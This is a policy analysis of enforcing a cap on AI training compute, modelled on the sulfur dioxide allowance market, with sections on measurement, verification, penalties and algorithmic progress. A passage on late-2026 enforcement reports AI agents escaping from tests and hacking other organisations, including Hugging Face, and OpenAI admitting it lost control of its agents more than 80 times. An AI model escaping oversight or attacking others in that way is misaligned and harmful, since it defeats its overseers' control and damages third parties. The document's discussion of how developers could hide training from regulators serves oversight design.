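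Other remedies work poorly with so few traders. In an annual auction like EPA's, C could outbid A again. Making unused permits expire would not stop C, because it does use the extra block, though for work worth only $100 million. A limit of two blocks per developer would prevent C from hoarding, but it would also prevent A from buying the block it could use best. The regulator would have to judge why each company wanted the permits to allow one purchase and stop the other, which EPA never had to do with sulfur dioxide allowances.

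## Can training compute be measured as reliably as sulfur dioxide?

At present, developers estimate their own training compute, the EU accepts errors of up to 30 percent, and regulators have no independent way to check the figures. Outsiders could count chips and hours fairly well, but they would find it much harder to learn how many operations those chips performed and how many of the operations went into training.

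### Counting from the hardware

A developer can estimate its training compute from the chips it used:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization

Utilization, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve, is well below 100 percent because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or the results of earlier calculations. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, an outside study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) put utilization at 20 to 60 percent for language models.

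Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 90 days at 40 percent utilization, and each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is:

100,000 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3.1×10^26 FLOP

A regulator could check the number of chips and the dates, and the manufacturer publishes the chips' peak speed. Utilization is the hardest input to verify because only the developer knows it. The table shows how far off an estimate that assumes 40 percent utilization would be.

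| True utilization | True training compute | Compared with the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6×10^26 | 50% lower |
| 30% | 2.3×10^26 | 25% lower |
| 40% | 3.1×10^26 | the same |
| 50% | 3.9×10^26 | 25% higher |
| 60% | 4.7×10^26 | 50% higher |

A developer that achieved 50 percent utilization but reported 40 percent would underreport its training compute by 7.8×10^25 FLOP, nearly eight times the EU's threshold of 10^25. An inspector could not detect this by counting the chips and checking the dates.

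### Counting from the model

The second method ignores the chips and uses the size of the model and the amount of data:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the chips multiply by each parameter and add up the results, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations. A model with one trillion active parameters and 50 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

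6 × 10^12 × 5×10^13 = 3×10^26 FLOP

Many large models use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, to process each token. If a model had one trillion active parameters and five trillion in all, an estimate of its training compute based on all five trillion would be five times too high.

The formula leaves out some computation, mainly the arithmetic that relates each token to the others in a long text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8×10^25 FLOP from the simple formula and 4.06×10^25 from a more detailed calculation, a difference of about 6 percent.

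The two methods agree less well with each other, differing by a factor of 1.4 on average when the researchers applied both to 23 models. They recommend that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean (the square root of their product). Comparing the figures would catch some honest mistakes, but they suggest treating a mismatch as evidence of a violation only if it is implausibly large, such as a factor of more than ten. They acknowledge that the comparison would not expose fraud, because the developer supplies both figures and could adjust the utilization and the token count until they matched.

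### What counts in the EU

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how developers should estimate compute for the AI Act. They are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, which is training material that an AI model produces. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

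Developers do not have to count compute that they spend on:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- testing a model without improving it
- research that improves a model only through what people learn from it, including failed experiments
- training a larger "parent" model whose outputs a smaller model learns to imitate
- training helper models, such as those that score another model's answers
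- repeating calculations to save memory.

Excluding parent models could leave a large amount of compute uncounted. A developer could train a parent model with 10^26 FLOP, keep it private, and use it to train a smaller model that counts as only 10^24 FLOP plus the compute the parent used to generate training data.

Developers may use any method of estimation, as long as the result is accurate to within 30 percent "in the providers' best judgement". For the 3.1×10^26 FLOP run, 30 percent is 9.3×10^25 FLOP, over nine times the EU's threshold. This margin does little harm under the current law, because the run is far above the threshold even if the estimate is 30 percent off. But under a quota, a developer with permits for 3.1×10^26 FLOP could perform 4.0×10^26, report 3.1×10^26, and still be within the margin.

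A sulfur dioxide stack monitor must come within 10 percent of EPA's reference method, and its owner must correct readings that are consistently low. AI developers have no reference method to test their estimates against, and the guidelines do not require them to correct consistent underestimates. Errors at thousands of power plant units also partly cancel out in the national total, but with only five or ten AI developers, one bad estimate could be a large share of the cap.

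### Problems that smokestacks do not have

The Acid Rain Program counts every ton of sulfur dioxide that leaves a stack, whatever the plant was generating electricity for. A data center might use the same chips to train a model, test it and serve customers in a single day, and only some of that work would count toward a limit on training compute.

Whether compute counts as training compute sometimes depends on what happens later. Under the EU guidelines, compute used for an experiment in generating synthetic data counts if the developer trains a model on the results, but not if the experiment fails and the developer discards them. If a company trains a new model on answers that an older one gave to customers, the compute that produced those answers would seem to become training compute months later.

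Disagreements about what to count can change the total more than any measurement error. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and combines them into one. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest, for a total of 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission says developers should include the compute used to train the combined parts, which suggests a total of 10^26 FLOP.

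Reinforcement learning makes the line between training and inference especially hard to draw. A model attempts problems, which is inference, and the developer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely, which is training. Suppose a model writes 16 equally long answers to each question, and the developer trains it only on the best one. For each parameter and each token in the best answer, writing all 16 answers takes 32 operations and training takes 6. The standard formula would count only the 6 training operations, although the other 32 are just as necessary.

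The gap can be much wider when a program generates its own training data. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4×10^13 FLOP to choose each move and 10^11 FLOP to learn from it, according to Erben and colleagues. Counting the games therefore makes its training compute more than 500 times larger. Erben and colleagues recommend counting them, and the EU's general rule would also include them.

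Measuring compute at the hardware would count all this work, but also any work done for customers on the same chips. Erben and colleagues note that current tools cannot measure utilization separately for two jobs that share a chip.

Number formats also complicate measurement, because chips calculate faster when they store numbers with fewer digits. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists the peak speeds of Nvidia's A100 chip as 19.5 trillion operations per second on ordinary 32-bit numbers, 312 trillion on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit whole numbers. An inspector who knows only how many A100s a developer used, and for how long, could therefore misjudge the training compute by a factor of two or more.

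The EU counts all floating-point operations equally, whatever their precision. One reason to do so is that, according to Erben and colleagues, a model trained on 32-bit numbers is only marginally better than one trained with the same number of FLOP at 16 bits. But the EU's threshold mentions only floating-point operations, which strictly speaking exclude operations on whole numbers. President Biden's 2023 order counted both kinds.

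Even a perfect counter on every chip would often record more compute than the EU requires developers to report, because developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the number of operations per parameter and token from six to eight, so the counter would show a third more compute than the reportable figure. Developers could also split training runs to stay below a limit, as Christoph acknowledges.

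Finally, regulators depend on the developer's own logs. Power plant owners also run their own monitors, but an outside tester can put a second instrument in the stack. No outsider can directly observe a developer's utilization or count its training tokens. The logs are also very large. Erben and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes, and they suggest that regulators accept averages instead of a log for each chip. Averages would save work but make false entries harder to spot.

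### How outsiders could check

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on compute figures reported by developers, without setting up an independent technical way to verify them. Ansari also rated 20 possible mechanisms by how close each is to being used. The table combines some of those ratings with the results of newer experiments.

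| Method | What it could show | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | How many chips a customer rented, and for how long | In everyday use for billing |
| Power readings | Whether a site is busy, and perhaps whether it is training | Meters in use; training detection at the test stage |
| Chip register | Who owns which chips | Designed, with no research obstacle |
| On-chip metering | How many FLOP each chip performed | Designed, with no secure working version |
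| Replaying training steps | Whether the declared run produced the declared model | Tested on small models |
| Cryptographic proof of training | The same, without revealing the model | Too costly for large models |

Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because they bill for that use. For the 90-day run, the records would show 216 million chip-hours. At peak speed those chips could have performed 7.8×10^26 FLOP, so the developer cannot have used more than that. A regulator could not confirm from the records that the developer used only 3.1×10^26 FLOP, or that it spent the time on training. The records also exclude companies that own their data centers, and a customer could spread its work across several providers. The EU would also face a legal problem, because about 75 percent of data centers are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues.

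The power drawn by a large training run rises and falls about once a second, as the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that looks for this pattern in the power supply of a whole data center. In simulated power data, the program detected at least 96 percent of training runs whose operators made no attempt to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Other computing work with a similar power pattern can also trigger a detection.

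Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took a different approach and tested it on a real chip, an Nvidia H200. He first recorded the electric current while the chip did permitted work, then flagged any current that looked different. This caught at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained training, even when he disguised it. If the recordings leave out some of the permitted work, the method may raise false alarms almost constantly, and if someone has tampered with them, it may miss training altogether. He also tested only one chip, which doesn't show that the method would work on 100,000.

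Both experiments were about whether a chip or data center is training, but to enforce a quota, a regulator also has to know how much training it does. Power use is a poor measure of this, because the energy needed for one operation depends on the number format, the chip's voltage and even the numbers being multiplied. For A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden computation a regulator could not rule out using a power meter. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times everything the chips could have done in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster format. With the most extra checks they considered, it fell to 0.059.

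These are upper limits, and a real operator might not be able to hide that much. Still, if the lower figure also held for the 100,000 newer chips in the example, even a regulator with every extra check in place could not rule out 4.6×10^25 hidden FLOP over 90 days, more than four times the EU's threshold.

**Chip registers.** A government could give every advanced chip an identification number and require companies to report each sale or move. Ansari thinks this needs engineering but no new research, and the small number of chip makers would help. Servers at known locations could check where a chip is by sending it coded messages and timing the replies. Since signals cannot travel faster than light, a quick reply proves the chip is nearby. A regulator could learn from the register how many chips a developer has and how fast they are, but not what the chips are doing. The number of chips and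 their speed are two of the four numbers in the hardware formula.

A meter inside each chip would come closest to a stack monitor. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track FLOP, but they were designed for finding faults, and software can access them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that the H100 has no built-in way to keep sealed logs. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop secure mechanisms, and another 4 years to get them into enough data centers. If work had started when Ansari's paper appeared in April 2026, the rollout would finish in late 2031 at the earliest. Stack monitors, by contrast, already existed when EPA wrote its rules in 1993.

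A separate security processor, attached to existing chips in a tamper-proof case, might be quicker. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years. About a year and a half later, Ansari still classed the idea as needing research and development.

A developer could save copies of its model throughout training, along with a record of the data it used at each step. An auditor could then repeat a few steps and check whether one saved copy leads to the next. If 1 percent of the steps were false, an auditor who replayed 300 at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false step. In a run of a million equal steps, this would take 0.03 percent of the original compute.

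Different chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, so an honest replay may not match the original run exactly. In *OPEN-1B* (2026), the AI company Gensyn describes fixing the order of the calculations so that anyone can repeat any step of its distributed training run on a single ordinary machine. *OVIG* (2026) describes a method that tolerates small honest differences between machines. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) combine occasional replays with quick tests of how the model behaves as it learns. They tried this on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, while the model in the example has a trillion active parameters.

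Cryptographic proofs could in principle show, without revealing the model or the data, that a developer followed its declared steps. According to *OVIG*, these proofs are still too expensive and difficult to use routinely on large models.

Replays and proofs can confirm that a declared run happened as described, but a developer could pass every check while secretly training a second model on other chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the search for undeclared work as a separate task. Compute accounting is one way to combine the two tasks. The developer lists what all its chips did, inspectors verify the list, and the developer then shows that too few chip-hours are left for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart warn that this last step is hard with most methods of telling training from other work.

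In the meantime, employees may be the best source of information about hidden training runs. Baker and colleagues note that large AI projects involve hundreds of people, any of whom might report a hidden run, and that whistleblower programs need no new technology. But they think a determined company might be able to limit knowledge of the run to a small, loyal group.

### A substitute data rule for compute

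When a stack monitor fails, the plant's owner often has to report a deliberately high estimate of emissions for the missing hours. A regulator could treat missing compute logs the same way by counting every unlogged chip-hour as training at the chip's peak speed.

Existing proposals already include parts of this idea. If a regulator cannot tell which number format a developer used, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the smallest, which has the highest peak speed. Baker and colleagues would have inspectors assume high utilization, so that a developer could not hide compute by running its chips more efficiently than inspectors expected.

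Suppose the cluster of 100,000 chips runs for one day without valid logs. At its usual 40 percent utilization, it performs 3.5×10^24 FLOP. The table shows how much compute the developer would need permits for under four possible rules, assuming the chips are twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

| Rule for the missing day | FLOP charged | Extra FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the hours before and after (40%) | 3.5×10^24 | 0 |
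| Highest recent utilization (50%) | 4.3×10^24 | 0.9×10^24 |
| Peak speed, 16-bit | 8.6×10^24 | 5.2×10^24 |
| Peak speed, 8-bit | 1.7×10^25 | 1.4×10^25 |

If permits cost $600 million per 10^27 FLOP, the strictest rule would cost the developer about $8 million for the day. That would be a strong reason to keep good logs, as long as permits kept their value.

EPA lets owners with reliable monitors fill short gaps with an average of the readings on either side. Using the same rule for compute would be a mistake, because a cluster can switch quickly from serving customers to training and back. A developer could turn off its logs during each secret training session, and the average would count only the ordinary work before and after. A compute regulator should count even short gaps as training at peak speed.

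Careful developers could accept the strictest rule. It would add about 4 percent to a developer's total if 1 percent of the chip-hours in the 90-day run lacked logs, and 80 percent if 20 percent lacked them. Chips that were switched off should not count, and a simple power reading could support the developer's claim that they were off.

The rule would deal only with missing logs. A developer could still keep complete but false ones, for example by recording secret training as inference for customers. The power experiments are more promising for detecting this than for counting FLOP, because the regulator would only need to know whether an hour logged as inference looked like training. The regulator would also need a chip register, because it cannot charge for chips it does not know about.

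A simpler rule would count all training as if the chips ran at peak speed, whether or not it was logged. Permits would then in effect cover chip-hours, which cloud companies already count, and nobody would have to measure utilization. But a developer with 60 percent utilization would get three times as much training from the same permit as one with 20 percent. This would be like requiring power plants to hold permits for the coal they burn, whether or not they have scrubbers.

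High substitute values would protect a cap on total compute, but they would not be enough to enforce a ceiling on the size of a single model, because the regulator would not know which model the unlogged work had gone into. To be safe, the regulator could add all of that work to the developer's largest declared run. With a ceiling of 2×10^27 FLOP, a developer that declared a run of 1.9×10^27 FLOP and had another 2×10^26 FLOP unlogged would then be over the limit.

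## Would automatic penalties deter a frontier developer?

The sulfur dioxide fine worked because a plant owner who cheated could gain no more than the price of the missing allowances. A developer that exceeds its compute quota might gain a lead over its rivals worth many times the price of the permits. No fine in current AI law would offset a gain that large, and some developers could not pay a fine that would.

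### How large the fine would have to be

Suppose a developer wants to train a model larger than its quota allows. The extra permits are worth $1 billion, and the model would give the developer a lead worth $50 billion after the cost of chips and power. As with sulfur dioxide, a fine deters cheating if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the gain.

If other developers will sell the permits for $1 billion, the developer gains only $1 billion by cheating, because it could buy the permits and get the lead legally. Power plant owners were in this position. But a rival might refuse to sell, or the government might limit the size of any single model. The developer could then get the lead only by cheating, and would gain the full $50 billion.

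The fine can be smaller if the regulator also takes away some of what the developer gained:

fine needed = (gain ÷ chance of detection) − value taken away

| Gain from cheating | Value taken away | Fine needed at 90% detection | Fine needed at 50% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (permits) | None | $1.1 billion | $2 billion |
| $50 billion (lead) | None | $55.6 billion | $100 billion |
| $50 billion (lead) | Half the lead | $30.6 billion | $75 billion |
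| $50 billion (lead) | The whole lead | $5.6 billion | $50 billion |

In 1996 the sulfur dioxide fine was 20 times the price of an allowance. If a developer's missing compute permits would have cost $1 billion, a fine at the same multiple would be $20 billion. Even if detection were certain, that fine would not deter a developer that could keep its lead.

OpenAI and Anthropic each have annual revenue in the tens of billions of dollars. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion, the two fines in the second row are more than one year's and two years' revenue, respectively. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025 and could probably pay either fine.

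The $50 billion is only an assumption. A lead would be worth less if rivals caught up within a few months, and more if the new model could help build its successor.

### When a company cannot pay

A fine can't take more than a company has. Suppose a developer is worth $20 billion before an illegal training run. It gains $50 billion if it gets away with the run and loses the full $20 billion if it is caught. At a 50 percent chance of detection, it comes out $15 billion ahead on average, and raising the fine makes no difference. Only a chance of detection above 71 percent would deter it.

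For a company worth $500 billion, the same calculation gives 9 percent. Investors value the leading developers at hundreds of billions of dollars, so these companies have a lot to lose if the law allows a fine of that size. A US court might strike down a $100 billion fine as unconstitutionally excessive. Newcomers and developers that are falling behind are the hardest to deter.

Investors may be willing to fund the gamble because they can lose only what they put in. A fund with stakes in many companies can accept some failures if one success pays for them. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also invest in other developers, but they have more to lose because they would need a regulator's goodwill for their own AI work.

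### Fines in current AI law

The EU has by far the largest fines. Article 101 of the AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion, the cap is $1.5 billion. With a 90 percent chance of detection, a fine that large would deter the developer from evading $1 billion worth of permits. With a 50 percent chance it would not, and the $50 billion lead is 33 times the maximum fine.

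The EU fine is also not automatic, unlike the sulfur dioxide penalty. The Commission has to send the company its preliminary findings, give it a hearing and find that it broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

American states have much smaller fines. In California, a large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish a required document, making a false statement, failing to report an incident or breaking its own safety framework. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15*, only the Attorney General can collect the money, and must sue to do so. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that legislators had started with a maximum of $10 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York also cut its maximum fines by 90 percent, to $1 million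 for a developer's first violation and $3 million for any later one.

California's legislature had earlier passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. It capped penalties at 10 percent of the cost of the compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, according to *California's SB 53: The First Frontier AI Law, Explained*, a guide from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. If the compute for a run cost $1 billion, the first fine could have reached $100 million. Such a fine would grow with the size of training runs, but $100 million is only 0.2 percent of the $50 billion lead.

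All these fines are for failures such as not reporting an incident, so a compute cap would need its own penalties.

### Enforcement by late 2026

*The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission has been able to fine developers and restrict their access to the EU market since August 2. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

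In October the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which AI agents escaped from tests and hacked other organizations. By December 6 it was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal cases could open in December or January.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Act exempts research and that lawyers quoted in the press doubt it covers testing before release. If a compute cap had the same exemption, a developer could train a model that exceeds its quota, use it only for its own research and argue that the law did not apply.

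California sued OpenAI on November 16 over one of the same incidents, an attack on the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The state is relying on its general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, OpenAI's foundation and its company.

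According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. The total could be much higher if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of customers the company misled.

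*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices. This would come closer to taking away the gain from breaking the rules. But a lead in AI might not produce profits for years, and a court would struggle to work out how much of a company's later income came from one training run.

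OpenAI told Boone that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has strengthened its safeguards. The Attorney General accuses OpenAI of giving investigators little more than public information and redacted messages. The state sued nearly four months after the attack and still has to prove its case.

A compute regulator could avoid such a dispute when a developer reports using more than its quota. It would only have to compare the reported compute with the quota, as EPA compares emissions with allowances, and the fine could be automatic. But if a developer hid a training run, the regulator would first have to prove that the run happened. The developer could also dispute how much compute it used, since estimates can easily be off by 30 percent.

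### Penalties other than fines

A quota applies to licensed developers, so a regulator could suspend or withdraw the license. A ban on new training might work better than a complete shutdown. If an illegal run put a developer six months ahead, a one-year ban would give its rivals time to catch up. Its customers could keep using its older models during the ban. The ban would be less effective if the developer could keep using the new model to prepare for its next run.

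The regulator could also order chip makers and cloud companies to stop supplying the developer. This would hurt a company that rents its hardware much more than it would hurt Google. Chips already in a developer's own buildings would keep working unless someone disconnected them.

These penalties do not depend on how much cash the company has, but a regulator may be afraid to use them. During California's electricity crisis, officials let power plants that had exceeded their emissions limits keep running to avoid blackouts. If hospitals, banks and government agencies rely on a developer's models, officials may hesitate to cut the developer off for fear of disrupting those services.

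Personal liability avoids some of this difficulty, because a developer can keep serving its customers while a court tries one of its executives. A compute law could require the chief executive to certify every large training run, much as a named person certifies each power plant's figures. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the executive knew about a hidden run, and a company can agree in advance to pay its executives' legal costs.

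### Does the surrender rule work for compute?

Surrendering allowances later nearly makes up for excess sulfur dioxide emissions, but it would do much less to make up for a model that a developer has already trained.

Suppose a developer with a quota of 2×10^27 FLOP a year trains one model with 3×10^27. Under the same rule it would lose 10^27 FLOP from next year's quota, so its total over the two years would still be 4×10^27. But it would keep a model trained with 50 percent more compute than its quota allowed. It could also use that model to write code or training data, and so get more out of next year's smaller quota. The surrender rule would in effect let any developer willing to pay the fine borrow compute from the following year.

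The regulator could demand two or three permits for each one a developer lacks. This would make exceeding the limit more expensive, but the model would still exist.

American regulators have already made companies delete models. A 2021 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required the photo storage company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models it had built from its users' pictures. Deleting an over-quota model soon enough would remove much of the developer's lead. In the example, if it removed all of the lead, the fine needed to deter the developer at a 90 percent chance of detection would fall from $55.6 billion to $5.6 billion.

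But a regulator would find it hard to be sure that every copy of a model had been deleted. A trillion-parameter model stored as 16-bit numbers takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The developer may also have used the model to train smaller ones, which the regulator would have to find and delete too. The developer's researchers would still remember what they learned from the training run.

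The regulator could instead impound the model until the developer had surrendered enough permits to cover the excess. This would fit the surrender rule better, because the developer could no longer use next year's compute early. Safety researchers could study the model in the meantime, and nobody would destroy a valuable model over an honest counting mistake. However, the regulator would have to protect the model from theft, and secret copies would be as much of a problem as with deletion.

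A European Commission spokesman said in September that the EU can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Recalling a model takes it off the market, so a recall would do little about a model that its developer had never sold.

### Approval before training

Because a trained model is hard to take back, a regulator could require approval before a large run begins. The developer would declare the size of the run and hand over the permits for it in advance. The regulator would check that there were enough permits and that the run was below any ceiling on a single model. To go beyond the declared size, the developer would first have to hand over more permits.

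EPA can settle accounts after the year ends, but a compute regulator would need to act during the run. If a developer spread 3×10^27 FLOP evenly over 90 days, it would pass a quota of 2×10^27 on day 60. With weekly reports, the regulator would have about three weeks to stop the run, while a quarterly report like those from power plants could arrive after the model was finished.

Approval could be quick if officials only checked the numbers, much as EPA records allowance trades without judging them. It would take longer if they also had to decide whether the model was safe to train. That decision would give them a great deal of power over which companies got ahead, and they would have to make it before anyone could test the model.

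A draft US Senate bill would let the federal government block unsafe models at release, but not before training (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Congress has been slow to act on AI. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in summer 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

A developer planning a secret run would not ask for approval, so penalties would still be necessary. But requiring approval would help with mostly honest developers that might otherwise let a promising run exceed the limit and pay the fine. The regulator could also tell cloud companies not to start a large run without an approval number, which would make secret runs on rented chips harder.

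### Enforcement between states

All the plants in the Acid Rain Program are in the United States, and their owners cannot move them abroad. EPA keeps the allowance accounts, so it can deduct allowances without the owner's consent. It charges interest on late fines under a federal debt collection law, according to J. J. Keller, and can go to court if an owner refuses to pay. A government could have similar power over the developers and data centers in its own territory, but it could not penalize training in countries outside the system.

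If several countries agreed to a cap, no court could force them all to obey it. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, had a stricter surrender rule than the Acid Rain Program. A country that exceeded its limit for 2008 to 2012 had to make up the excess in the next period, plus another 30 percent, and could not sell allowances in the meantime. Canada was on course to miss its target by a wide margin. In December 2011 it announced its withdrawal, which the treaty allowed, and it never had to make up the excess.

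Governments may also value a lead in AI for military reasons. A government that thinks the lead could decide a war will not give it up to avoid a fine, and may order a company to break the limit or protect one that does. The gain from breaking the limit then has no clear dollar value to compare with the penalty.

Countries can still punish each other by restricting trade. The United States and its allies control most of the supply of advanced chips, so they could threaten to cut off a country that cheated. China could not make an equally strong threat about chips if the United States cheated. The EU's large market also gives its regulators influence over foreign companies, but not over a developer that sells only in its own country. The threat in Plan A to destroy a cheating country's computing hardware would work against either the United States or China, but it would risk starting a war.

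Between countries, requiring approval before training would be more useful than imposing a fine afterward, because nobody would have to collect money from a government. Each country would need to let foreign inspectors check its large data centers during training runs. If a country refused, the others would at least have a warning before the model was finished.

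## Does limiting compute limit the harm?

Sulfur dioxide damages lungs and lakes directly, so capping tons emitted comes close to capping harm. Computation does no direct harm, and in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. The danger can therefore grow while total training compute stays the same, because developers may get more capability from each FLOP, put more of the total into one model, or make models more capable without much extra training.

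### Better algorithms loosen the cap

A compute cap becomes less strict as training methods improve, because a developer can build a more capable model with the same number of FLOP. The sulfur market did not have this problem. Better scrubbers made the sulfur cap cheaper to meet, and a ton of the gas did not become more poisonous each year.

Researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency by how quickly the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls. The best-known estimate comes from Anson Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of 231 language models. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study found that this compute halved every 8.4 months, which other researchers round to a threefold gain each year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho now guesses that the gain is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of twofold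 to fiftyfold. That figure includes post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pre-training.

Other estimates are further apart. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 to 60 for models from 2023 to 2025. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models with the methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, and found a gain of only 1.57. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues reconstructed the gains from individual inventions and got 2.1.

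The table applies each rate to a fixed cap of 10^27 FLOP. The third column gives the compute a developer would have needed with the starting year's algorithms to match what the cap allows three years later.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Equivalent after three years | Time to loosen tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57 | 3.9×10^27 | 5.1 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 9.3×10^27 | 3.1 years |
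| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 2.7×10^28 | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 10^30 | 1 year |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 | 4×10^30 to 2×10^32 | 7 to 10 months |

The highest estimates probably exaggerate how fast a cap would loosen. They are based on few models, and developers sometimes train for the benchmarks that researchers use to measure progress. The estimates may also include gains from distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate a larger one. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability, but Epoch AI points out that it does not raise capability above the larger model's level. If a cap had prevented developers from training the larger model, they could not have distilled the small one from it.

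Agreement between estimates is also less reassuring than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that imply halving times of six to eight months. But one is based on the compute needed for a fixed level of performance, another is based on the falling prices of open models, and the third is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

More efficient algorithms also make training runs easier to hide. Scher and Thiergart calculate that if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024.

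### Would a cap slow down the algorithms too?

Better algorithms make a compute cap less effective over time, but the cap might slow this process if those algorithms themselves depend on large amounts of compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) calls an advance compute-dependent if it helps little at a small scale but a lot at a large one.

Gundlach and colleagues think most past algorithmic progress depended on compute. They compared the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extended these trends to the compute budgets of 2023 and estimated that efficiency had improved 3,360-fold since 2012. Two compute-dependent changes, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data,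 produced 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

Their largest experiments were tiny, so this result depends on extrapolating the trends across about five orders of magnitude. If it holds, only a small part of past progress was independent of scale. *Efficiency vs Capability* estimates that part at about 9 percent a year. At that rate, the compute allowed under a cap would take about 26 years to become ten times as effective.

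But that rate would apply only if nobody made another advance as large as the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching from the LSTM to an early Transformer increased compute efficiency 352-fold at 2023 compute levels. If a government had capped training compute at that level before the Transformer was invented, the switch could still have had the same effect as raising the cap 352-fold. At 10^16 FLOP, all the progress since 2012 might have increased efficiency only 20-fold. Because these gains depend on compute, they weaken a cap set far below the frontier much less than one set near it.

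Inventing a better algorithm may not take much compute either. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, looked up the experiments behind 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, and a quarter needed almost none. The experiments in the original Transformer paper used about 4×10^19 FLOP, one 25-millionth of a 10^27 FLOP cap. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

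His figures leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing at larger scales. They also show the compute used for innovations growing 2.5-fold a year, so tight caps might have more effect in the future. But researchers short of compute would probably learn to use it more carefully.

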